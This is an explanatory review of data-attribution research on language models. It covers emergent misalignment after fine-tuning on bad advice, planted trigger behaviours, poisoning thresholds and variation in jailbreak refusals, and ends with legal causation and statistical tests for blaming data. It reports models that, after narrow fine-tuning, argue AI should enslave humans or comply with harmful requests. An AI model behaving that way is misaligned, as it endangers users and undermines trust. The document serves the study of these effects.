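Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may argue that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a hard test for attribution because the harmful answers often look nothing like the training examples, so a search for similar text may not find the cause.

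*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI (2026), tested whether some harmful examples matter more than others. The researchers used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, one each on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 examples per dataset. They fine-tuned the open language model OLMo 3 7B on one dataset at a time, then asked it 44 questions ten times each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of answers were misaligned before fine-tuning, compared with about 45% after fine-tuning on the career advice.

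To score the training examples, the researchers computed a gradient for each answer and weighted it by how far the answer's rating was from the average for that question. Harmful and harmless answers to the same question therefore had weights with opposite signs, which canceled out what the answers had in common, such as being in English. They then combined the weighted gradients and compared the result with each training example's gradient, using either influence functions or the gradient cosine.

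They checked the scores by removing 20% of the examples and retraining. For each way of choosing the 20%, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four initialization seeds and three data orders. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the initialization seed changed only the small adapters that fine-tuning adds. The table gives approximate results for the career advice.

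| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | 45% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | 47% |

All of the removed examples were bad advice, yet removing one fifth lowered the misalignment rate and removing another fifth raised it. The least influential advice was often fairly mild. One example recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, while one of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. Training on mild examples may dilute the effect of the blunt ones. How wrong or overconfident the advice was only partly predicted its influence, and filtering by such qualities worked less well than filtering by influence scores.

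Twelve runs per arm are enough to detect a 5-point drop if the standard deviation between runs is below about 4.4 points, according to the earlier sample-size formula. The 12 runs reuse the same few initializations and data orders, so they provide somewhat less information than 12 independent runs. The 15-point gap between removing the most and the least influential examples is therefore stronger evidence than the 5-point drop.

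Paulo and colleagues split the ranking into tenths and trained on one tenth at a time. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it. The rates for the tenths in between mostly followed the ranking.

But the data was also highly redundant. A random 5% of the advice (295 examples) produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset. Removing any single example would therefore probably change very little, even if it ranked first with every seed.

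### How much the lists overlap

Scores from different seeds of the same model have a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two seeds would agree on about 62 to 70% of the most influential fifth of examples, compared with 20% by chance. A developer who planned to remove 1,180 examples would replace 350 to 450 of them with others after a rerun.

Different models agreed less. On the car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, at which two models would share about a third to a half of their top-scoring fifth of the training data. On the career and education advice, some pairs had correlations below zero. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data, another model's scores usually worked less well than OLMo's own.

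The scores probably agree across seeds partly because the runs share their pretrained weights and because the scores explain an average over 440 answers instead of the loss on one image. Scores based on 22 of the 44 questions worked about as well as scores based on all 44. Nguyen and colleagues found with small image classifiers that the gradient cosine can also be steadier than the effect it estimates, so the true effects might agree less than the scores do.

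The scores are repeatable, and they also predicted what happened across a dozen new retraining runs, which makes them useful for explaining the training recipe. But the smallest group that Paulo and colleagues tested by retraining was 1% of the data, or 59 examples, so the results can't confirm the score of any single piece of advice.

### Changing the method instead of the seed

Other attributions of emergent misalignment have mostly compared methods, and the methods sometimes agree less than Paulo and colleagues' seeds did. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets that were half harmful and half harmless. Their method, Concept Influence, applies the influence-function formula to a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as being evil, instead of to a particular answer. If $f_v(x)$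 measures the activity along direction $v$ on a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait with both Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, though Concept Influence generally worked better. Yet the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Changing the definition of the behavior may well change the list of top examples more than a rerun would, although the comparison with Paulo and colleagues' seeds is rough because the datasets differ.

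*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, found disagreement about whole groups of data. It studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with some harmful requests during preference training, where a model learns to favor one of two responses. Removing the 30,000 of the 378,000 training pairs that best matched this change cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%.

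Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers tried to identify the four most responsible. Four ranking methods each produced a different set of four models. Dropping every pair that included a response from one of these sets cut harmful responses by 84%. However, if the 20 models contributed equally, this removed about 37% of the data, while the filter that cut harmful responses by 63% removed only 8%.

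Both studies compared methods rather than seeds. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) varied the seed in part of their work in *Follow the Gradient*. They began with two released models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, and compared the gradients of the training examples with those of the models' harmful answers. The AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones (0.5 is chance) was 0.865 for the Mistral model but only 0.604 for the Qwen model. They had only one fine-tuned model from each family, so this gap could come from the model family, the fine-tuning or the seed.

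Reddy and colleagues tested a filter on a larger dataset with three seeds. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched unsafe answers and retrained Qwen 3 1.7B. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 47.7% to 37.0% on one safety test, with standard errors below 2 points. On another test it fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, but the standard error for the unfiltered models was 4.4 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 7.6 points across seeds, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown no improvement or a much larger one.

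### Filters that seem to work or fail

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed half of the mixture in different ways and retrained OLMo 3 7B. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
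|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

Influence functions removed more of the risky advice than the method based on changes in internal activity, but left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps the activity-based method found more influential examples, but the table has only one rate per method, so the difference could also come from the seed. Influence functions did only slightly better than random removal, and because each rate comes from 800 answers, sampling error alone could explain that gap.

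These results seem to conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, whose safety classifier was worse than influence scores at choosing which data to remove. The amount of data removed may explain some of the difference. If half of a mixture is harmful, removing half of the data can eliminate all the harmful examples, so a filter only needs to recognize them. Removing only 20% leaves most of them in place, so the effect also depends on which ones are removed. When Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of an equal mixture of good and bad advice, their classifier recognized the bad advice almost perfectly (AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions), but filtering by influence still changed the misalignment rate slightly more.

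Rosser and Lee had less success with seven broader behaviors, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained such wording, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of all examples didn't reduce this behavior. Refusal was the only behavior that filtering clearly reduced. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the others to some degree.

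Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and two runs could list different examples without either missing a real cause.

One filter appeared to reduce a broad behavior, citing ethical frameworks. But that fine-tuning run went badly overall, and the model scored like one without fine-tuning on every other behavior too. Retraining with several seeds would show whether the filter or an unlucky run caused these scores.

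Documents that resemble a behavior may also do little to cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice and identified internal features that the harmful advice had strengthened. One feature in a Gemma model represented a harmful persona. When they artificially strengthened it in a model fine-tuned on harmless advice, up to 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

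Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most. They found stories about villains, domination and other harmful conduct, but fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did, so the format or phrasing of the data seems to matter as well as the subject. All the experiments used the same seed, so they don't show whether another fine-tuning run would strengthen the same features.

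### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, attribution can look much better than it is because a method may detect something that merely accompanies the behavior. Nautiyal planted the nonsense word "QZXBT" in a small language model, using three seeds, and checked for two such signals, gradient size and response fluency.

Gradient size matters because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ an advantage of

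$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $r$ is the reward. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the response. If four responses all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. If one of them earns a bonus of 8, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. A bonus of 1 would give exactly the same advantages.

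The planted bonus therefore produces large gradients just by making the rewards unequal, so gradient length alone could find the training steps with planted responses about as well as methods that looked for the planted behavior. Among the early steps that had changed the model, the targeted methods lost their advantage. On the first seed, 47.3% of the responses that gradient cosine selected had received the bonus, against 47.2% expected by chance.

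Even a perfect method could have reached only about 58%, because Nautiyal recorded one gradient per step. Scores based on that gradient could not distinguish between responses in the same step.

Scoring each response separately removed this limit but let fluency confound the scores. By that stage, 82 to 93% of the responses contained the planted word. The model gave responses without it a low probability, so any score that favored probable text also favored the planted word. On the third seed, average log-probability ranked a response with the word above one without it 72% of the time. The gradient cosine, after subtracting each group's average gradient, did so only 67% of the time.

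Nautiyal corrected for fluency by subtracting the part of each score that fluency could predict, and compared pairs of responses with similar fluency. The scores described earlier, which flipped between seeds and between batches of responses, already include this correction. Nautiyal decided in advance to count direction as a real signal only if it clearly beat both chance and gradient length, and it did not do so in any of the three seeds.

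The gradients of the planted word itself gave a steadier result. Nautiyal compared them with a target gradient taken from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses. The cosines on the three seeds were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, all above the threshold of 0.05 he had set in advance. With an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

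A whole response contains many other words, whose gradients can mask this signal, so scoring individual words might make attribution more repeatable. However, the experiment involved a single nonsense word, and a behavior such as flattery has no single word to score. The model also used the same weights to read and write the nonsense word, which could make the gradients align more easily.

The retraining test described earlier was more consistent, because removing the rewarded responses weakened the planted behavior on all three seeds. If each seed counts as one observation, the average drop is 27 points with a standard error of 6, which is barely significant at the 5% level.

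The rewarded responses still explained only part of the behavior. On the first seed, the model produced the planted word on about 65% of test prompts even after those responses were removed. Nautiyal attributes this to the ten supervised examples that introduced the word before reinforcement learning began. Across runs, the rewarded responses mattered as a group, but there was no consistent way to recognize which individual responses taught the behavior.

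### Refusals after repeated pretraining

Fine-tuning reruns usually start from the same pretrained model, so they leave out variation from pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured that variation in 150 billion-parameter models. The models came from 25 data recipes, meaning pretraining datasets with particular sources and filters. For each recipe, the study pretrained three models with different seeds, then gave each model the same safety training twice, using a different seed each time.

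The study collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. It did not attribute this behavior to individual training examples. But if two runs behave differently on a prompt, accurate explanations of that behavior should often differ too.

With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would lower the correlation even between identical models. The study corrected for this with

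$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the observed Pearson correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how repeatable each model's own rates are.

Pairs of models from the same pretraining run had an average corrected correlation of 0.984, so a new seed for the safety training hardly changed which prompts they refused. The correlation fell to 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, and only a little further, to 0.779, for different data recipes. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The drop between pretraining runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, with a different set of safety training data, and when the researchers labeled answers from four of the models by hand.

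The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in the overall rate of failing to refuse, the pretraining run 32% and the safety training seed 19%. These figures are rough because they come from only 25 recipes. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share is 12% to 70%.

The correlations allow a similar split for the pattern of refusals across prompts, because a Pearson correlation ignores differences in the overall refusal rate. If the effects add up, 0.779 of the variance is common to all models, 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032 comes from the data recipe, 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173 from the pretraining run, and 1 − 0.984 = 0.016 from the safety training seed. The table gives each source's share of the variation between models.

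| Source of differences | How often models fail to refuse | Which prompts they fail to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Safety training seed | 19% | 7% |

The pattern was distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. When the researchers matched each of 75 models to the most similar of 75 others that differed only in safety training seed, they found the right pretraining run every time. But they identified the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar pretraining run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

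Data may still affect the pattern more than the table suggests. All models in the main comparison had the same safety training data, which may have caused some of their agreement. Their pretraining datasets were also similar. A dataset in which harmful requests are handled very differently might change the pattern much more than another seed would.

### Repeating the same pretraining seed

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The reruns had the same initial weights and data order as the original but used different hardware and software, and rounding could differ. The average correlation among the three base models was 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between different seeds and 0.985 within one pretraining run. Reusing the seed therefore produced less than a fifth of the increase in correlation that came from sharing a pretraining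 run.

Moving to new hardware explains little of this disagreement, since the two repeats agreed with each other (0.851) only slightly better than with the original (0.839 and 0.842). In partial repeats, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order gave a correlation of 0.822, within 0.001 of the result when neither was shared.

An analyst who repeats pretraining from the original seed may get a model that refuses about as often as the original overall, but refuses different prompts. An explanation of the new model's answer to one prompt might then explain a behavior the original model didn't have.

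### How often a behavior occurs and where

How often a behavior occurs may depend largely on the data, even if where it occurs depends on the training run. The refusal study is the main evidence for this, and the fine-tuning results are consistent with it. Paulo and colleagues could shift the overall misalignment rate in a predictable direction by changing the data, on average across 12 runs.

This is probably because a rate is an average, so differences cancel when one run refuses a prompt that another answers and the reverse happens on the next prompt. If all differences between runs were independent across prompts, averaging over 3,212 prompts would shrink them about 57-fold. But a single model's rate typically differed from its data recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, far too much for independent differences to explain. Pretraining runs must also differ in their general tendency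 to refuse.

That makes even the overall rate hard to judge from one model. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about as large as the typical error from using a single model. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against each recipe's six-model average. Using three pretraining runs reduced the typical error to 2.0 points.

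Reinforcement learning fits the pattern less well. Nautiyal's three models were trained with the same recipe but differed widely in how often they produced the planted word. Feng and colleagues' models also differed widely in how often they admitted failure. Each run generates its own training examples, so small early differences can affect how often a behavior is rewarded, and therefore how often the model shows it.

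For supervised training, the distinction suggests that explanations of an average over many prompts should be more repeatable than explanations of one answer. Paulo and colleagues found agreement between seeds, which is consistent with this, but they didn't measure it for single prompts. Kowal and colleagues found that filters based on the single most harmful answer worked about as well as filters based on the top five, so one answer can sometimes represent a broad trait. However, they chose strongly harmful answers, and the result may differ for an answer that only some runs produce.

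None of these studies compared influence scores between two pretraining runs on the same data. Paulo and colleagues' runs with different seeds all started from the same pretrained model, and the different models they compared also varied in pretraining data and architecture. The refusal study's base models would allow a cleaner test, because they are public and include three pretraining runs for each data recipe. Researchers could fine-tune the three models from one recipe on the same bad advice, score each example's influence on the overall misalignment rate and on individual answers, and compare both sets of scores between runs.

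## Can attribution assign blame or certify that harmful data mattered?

Attribution scores can help identify suspect data, but blaming or clearing that data requires retraining. An experiment with several seeds per arm can show that a body of data made a behavior more common. Showing that one document caused one model's behavior is much harder. Neither a low attribution score nor a non-significant experimental result shows that the data was harmless.

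### Four different claims

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and its training data included a forum full of quack cures. Someone who blames or defends the forum could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How instability affects it |
|---|---|---|
| This post caused this chatbot's answer | A replay of the original run without the post, with everything else fixed | Reruns with other seeds can't confirm or refute it |
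| This post makes such answers more likely in any run | Many runs with the post and many without it | The seed usually matters far more than one post, so the test may take thousands of runs |
| The whole forum makes such answers more likely | Several runs with the forum and several without it | A few dozen runs can be enough if the effect is large |
| The forum did not matter | Enough runs to rule out any effect worth caring about | Noise can hide a harmful effect |

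A post can make dangerous answers more likely in general without having caused the answer in question. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* gives the example of a man whose smoking raised his risk of a heart attack, although something quite different may have caused the one he had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*, the philosopher Eells considered causation in a single case independent of causation in general, and developed a separate theory for single cases.

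Suppose 60% of training runs with a certain post produce a model that gives the dangerous answer, compared with 40% of runs without the post. If one model trained on the post gives the answer, would the same seed have produced a safe model without the post?

With the post, 60% of seeds lead to the dangerous answer, and at most 40% of seeds can lead to it both with and without the post. The post therefore made the difference for at least 20% of seeds, or a third of the dangerous models. It could also have made the difference for every dangerous model, if the seeds that go wrong without the post are exactly the ones that go right with it. Even a perfect measurement of the average effect can only place the probability that the post made the difference for a dangerous model between one third and 1.

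The reverse inference fails too. A replay may show that one model would have been safe without the post, even though the post makes no difference on average.

### What counts as a cause?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Under this test, a defendant's action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to a training example. This is an analogy, because the legal rules concern what people do. Any blame would fall on whoever supplied or chose the data.

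The but-for test can miss causes. If two fires join and burn down a house, and each was enough to do so on its own, the house would still have burned if only one of them had occurred. The test therefore implies that neither fire caused the damage, a conclusion that courts uniformly reject.

Separate portions of the bad advice in training data can each be enough to cause misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad advice caused about as much misalignment as the whole dataset. If 20 suppliers had each provided 5%, removing any one supplier's data would probably have changed almost nothing, so none of the 20 would have been to blame under the but-for test.

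The same problem may grow with the size of the dataset. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, built an image generator from components trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. To remove an image's influence, they switched off the components trained on it instead of retraining the model. As the training data grew, they could attribute an output to a single source less often.

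Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, covers newer work by the same researchers. WebWire's press release about that work, *When AI art has no author*, suggests that for models trained on large datasets, the question of whose work went into an image may often have no answer. That is true if an answer has to name one necessary source. But there could be no such source in the case of the two fires either, and the training images still matter as a group.

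Legal theorists have proposed another test for such cases, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes because it is necessary to a set that leaves out the other fire. The closest equivalent for training data is an addition test, which trains a model on one suspect's data without the other suspects' data.

Paulo and colleagues' results show how much this can change the verdict. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%. Both rates were far above the rate before fine-tuning, so all 20 suppliers might fail an addition test, although some would have contributed much more than others.

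Addition tests can also miss causes. Suppose a hidden trigger works only if the model sees at least 200 poisoned documents, and three suppliers each contributed 100. Removing one supplier's documents leaves 200, so the trigger still works. Training on one supplier's documents alone doesn't produce the trigger. Only tests of pairs show that any two suppliers are enough. Courts impose liability when any two of three causes would have been enough, but an investigator has to think of testing the pairs. With 20 suppliers, there are over a million combinations.

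If one fire burns down a house before a second reaches it, the law instead treats only the first as a cause. Every-step TracIn similarly gives more credit to whichever of two identical documents came first in training. But a random shuffle sets that order, so this rule would choose which supplier to blame at random.

### When everything is a cause

The but-for test can also find too many causes. In one American case, a speeding train happened to be passing just as a tree fell. At another speed, the train would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so its speed passes the but-for test even though the speeding didn't make the tree fall.

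Unstable training produces the same kind of coincidence. One of Jordan's CIFAR-10 test images was classified correctly in 36% of runs. If removing any one training image disturbs a run as much as changing the seed does, then in a run that misclassified the test image, each removal would have about a 36% chance of fixing the error. About 18,000 of the 50,000 training images would pass the but-for test, and most of them would have nothing to do with the test image.

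According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts can handle such coincidences by asking whether the aspect that made the act wrongful was necessary for the harm. For the train, that means asking about speeding in general, not about its exact speed. An investigator could similarly replace a suspicious post with a harmless one of the same length and repeat the run. The replacement also specifies what the "world without the post" contains, which the but-for test leaves open.

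Replacing the harmful post with a harmless one in a single rerun isn't enough if training is unstable, because any change might flip the answer. The investigator could repeat both versions of the run many times with tiny changes, such as one altered bit in the initial weights. If the dangerous answer appears about equally often with either post, the harmful post's content doesn't explain it. This is less of a problem when training is smooth enough for single-model attribution to work.

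Probabilistic theories of causation don't require knowing what would have happened in one particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes their central idea as that causes raise the probability of their effects, all else being equal. Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. If someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns, nobody can prove that a crewmate would have thrown it in time. Courts may then ask whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. For training data, repeated runs can measure the chance of harm directly.

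### Is one run enough to blame a supplier?

The case for relying on one run is that the deployed model, which did the harm, came from one run. If an exact replay of that run without the forum data produces a safe chatbot, and the result holds under tiny changes to the run, the forum data made the difference. It may seem irrelevant that another seed would have produced a safe chatbot even with that data.

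A legal rule supports this view. A defendant is liable for an injury even if it happened only because the victim already had a highly unusual condition, such as a very thin skull. Unlucky initial weights are somewhat similar to such a condition, because they exist before the model sees any data.

The case against blaming the supplier is that the supplier could not foresee the seed. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, because punishing people for unforeseeable harm seems unfair and can't deter it. The law also generally excludes liability for harm that results from a coincidence. And if an act didn't raise the probability of the harm, the defendant isn't liable, even when the harm would not have happened without the act. The supplier of a document that makes half of all runs more dangerous and the other half equally less dangerous would not be liable under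 that rule.

A supplier can foresee the type of harm without knowing the seed, which weakens the objection about foreseeability. One legal test is whether the harm that happened was among the risks that made the act wrong. Someone who sells quack cures as training data for a medical chatbot can foresee dangerous medical advice. Such advice isn't a foreseeable result of selling a cookbook, even if a replay shows that training without the cookbook would have produced a safer model.

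So a fair accusation needs evidence that the data raises the chance of the harm, and one run can't provide it. If the data raises that chance a lot, the same evidence also helps explain much of the individual model's behavior. Suppose 2% of runs produce a dangerous chatbot without the forum and 50% do with it. By the earlier reasoning, at least 48 of every 50 dangerous chatbots trained with the forum, or 96%, would not have been dangerous without it. If the increase is only from 40% to 42%, that minimum falls to about 5%, and a replay is the only way to learn much about the deployed model.

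The developer's role also matters, because the developer chose the data and the seed and could have tested the model before releasing it. Under the legal rules, a later actor usually breaks the chain of responsibility only by acting intentionally or, in some cases, recklessly. Careless testing by the developer would therefore not necessarily clear the supplier, but knowingly releasing a dangerous model might. Some legal economists would set causation aside and put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That will often be the developer, who can test the finished model, while the supplier never sees it.

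### A removal test

To certify that a body of data mattered, an investigator can retrain without it and compare the results with those of removing random data:

1. Before training, write down the suspected data, the behavior, the test prompts and the number of runs. If attribution scores pick the suspects, compute them on models that play no part in the test.
2. Train several models without the suspected data, each with a different seed.
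3. Train the same number of models without an equal amount of random data, choosing new random data each time.
4. Measure how often each model shows the behavior, and count each model as one observation.
5. Report the difference between the two averages, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.

The random-removal control is necessary because removing any data shrinks the training set and usually shortens training. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, removing a random half of the data lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about a quarter, so a useless filter could have seemed to work. Paulo and colleagues also checked whether shorter training explained their results. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, and the effect of filtering barely changed.

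Suppose removing the suspected data lowers the average misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, and the rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The two rates match those for the career advice, but the 4 points are an assumption. With one run per arm, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points, which is larger than the 5-point effect. About 19% of the time, the model trained without the suspected data will have a higher misalignment rate than the control.

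With $n$ runs per arm, the 95% interval for the effect is

$$\hat d \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\hat d$ is the observed difference, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $t$ is a multiplier that shrinks toward 1.96 as the number of runs grows. For 12 runs per arm it is 2.07. The interval around an observed fall of 5 points is then 5 ± 3.4, or about 1.6 to 8.4.

| Runs per arm | Chance of getting the sign wrong | Interval around an observed 5-point fall | Chance of a significant result |
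|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Can't be calculated | None |
| 3 | 6% | −4.1 to 14.1 | About 22% |
| 5 | 2% | −0.8 to 10.8 | About 41% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1.6 to 8.4 | About 83% |
| 24 | Less than 0.01% | 2.7 to 7.3 | About 99% |

With 12 runs per arm, the investigator can conclude that the data mattered, but not whether it accounts for 2 or 8 points of the misalignment rate. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 7.6 points, the value implied by one of Reddy and colleagues' safety tests, the interval would be −1.4 to 11.4, which includes zero.

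The runs should also be as independent as possible. Paulo and colleagues' 12 runs used only four initializations. If nearly all the variation came from the initialization, the 12 models would provide only about as much information as four. The interval would then widen to −1.9 to 11.9, assuming no benefit from reusing the same seeds in both arms. Using 12 different initializations and 12 different data orders would avoid this problem without any extra training.

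A successful test supports a claim about the training recipe, including any pretrained model that all the runs started from.

### Testing thousands of suspects

Naming the suspected examples in advance matters because some examples will always rank highest, even if none of the data has any effect. If an investigator tests 5,900 examples with no effect, one at a time at the 5% level, then on average $5{,}900 \times 0.05 = 295$ of them will appear significant.

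Even if a few examples truly matter, most of the examples the test flags will be false positives. If 20 of the 5,900 examples matter and the test detects 80% of them, it will flag those 16 and about 294 that don't matter. Only about one in 20 flagged examples will be correctly flagged.

If all 5,900 tests share the same full-data models, the number of false accusations can also vary widely between studies, from hardly any in one to a thousand in another.

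The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 5,900 tests, only p-values below about 0.0000085 count as significant. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real effect then takes about 3.6 times as many runs, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

Testing whole suppliers is more practical than testing single examples. With ten harmless suppliers and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false accusation is 40%. A threshold of 0.5% per supplier reduces that to about 5% and requires only about 1.7 times as many runs as a single test at the 5% level. Each supplier's data probably has a much larger effect than a single example, so the total number of runs can be far lower.

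The same correction applies to less obvious choices. An investigator who tries four attribution methods, three behaviors and two checkpoints has 24 chances to find something, even if the final report mentions only one.

### Why "no significant effect" doesn't clear the data

A significance test is designed to limit false accusations, but it can easily miss real effects. In the example above, removing the data truly lowers the misalignment rate by 5 points. With three runs per arm, the test would find no significant effect almost four times out of five.

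*f-INE* treats failure to detect an effect as evidence that removing the data will probably have no statistically significant effect, "and so we wouldn't miss it." This is reasonable if the test had enough runs to detect any effect worth caring about. Otherwise, a developer could clear almost any dataset by running too few.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, such as 2 percentage points. The test then asks whether the data rules out anything larger. At the 5% level, the whole 90% interval for the effect has to lie between −2 and +2. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

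With 12 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either side of the observed difference. The data could not pass even if the two arms had exactly the same average. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing takes about

$$n \approx 17.1\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2 \text{ runs per arm}$$

where $m$ is the margin. That is 69 runs per arm for a margin of 2 points and about 274 for a margin of 1 point. If the only concern is that the data makes the model more dangerous, a one-sided test is enough, and a 2-point margin takes about 50 runs per arm. For a single document, whose effect might be a small fraction of a point, certification in this way is practically impossible.

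Some results are statistically significant but still pass an equivalence test. With 400 runs per arm, an observed effect of 0.8 points would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4, which excludes zero but falls within the 2-point margin.

An average can also hide rare failures. If some data makes one run in ten very dangerous, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 runs will show it. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A certificate for a high-stakes behavior should therefore report the worst run as well as the average.

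Even a perfect equivalence test can't distinguish harmless data from redundant data. If each of 20 sources is sufficient on its own, removing one has almost no effect, so each could pass. A removal test can also make harmful data look protective. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, removing the least influential fifth of the data raised the misalignment rate, but models trained only on that fifth still became misaligned. Within the subject of the training data, their misalignment rate was slightly below 80%, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

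A developer could therefore honestly certify only a narrow claim, for example that removing this data from this recipe changes the misalignment rate on these prompts by less than 2 points. To support a claim that the data is harmless, the developer would also need to add it to clean training data and run another equivalence test. Even then, the result would cover only the behaviors the developer measured.

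### Evidence in court

A brief search found no court rulings from 2025 or 2026 that relied on influence scores. The search did not cover regulators or AI laboratories, which may have used such scores.

Copyright cases have instead turned largely on what a model can output and how it affects the market. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books. The plaintiffs' expert, using the model most prone to reproducing text, reached 50 in 60% of tests. The court found this too little to matter and ruled for Meta. Such tests examine the released model itself, so they require no retraining and don't depend on what another seed would have produced.

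The court thought the authors might have won by arguing instead that Llama would flood the market with competing books, but they offered no evidence for this. Experiments that measure how much books as a group improve a model's writing ability could be relevant to that argument. They would need to remove a whole category of data, and retraining gives its most repeatable results for removals of that kind.

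As part of Meta's defense, an expert witness reportedly said that a single book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. Showing that a book did not matter requires setting a margin for what counts as a negligible effect and doing enough runs to rule out larger ones. Even then, each book may be replaceable on its own although the model would be much worse if all of them were removed.

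Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of copyright infringement. They expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. If they are right, a work could strongly influence a model without counting as copied. Lemley previously represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including *Kadrey*, but has no current clients.

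Attribution scores may matter more outside copyright law. Deng and colleagues list the data economy among the emerging applications of attribution, and a market that paid suppliers by their scores would give suppliers a reason to raise them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that participants can manipulate attribution scores without making the trained model less accurate.
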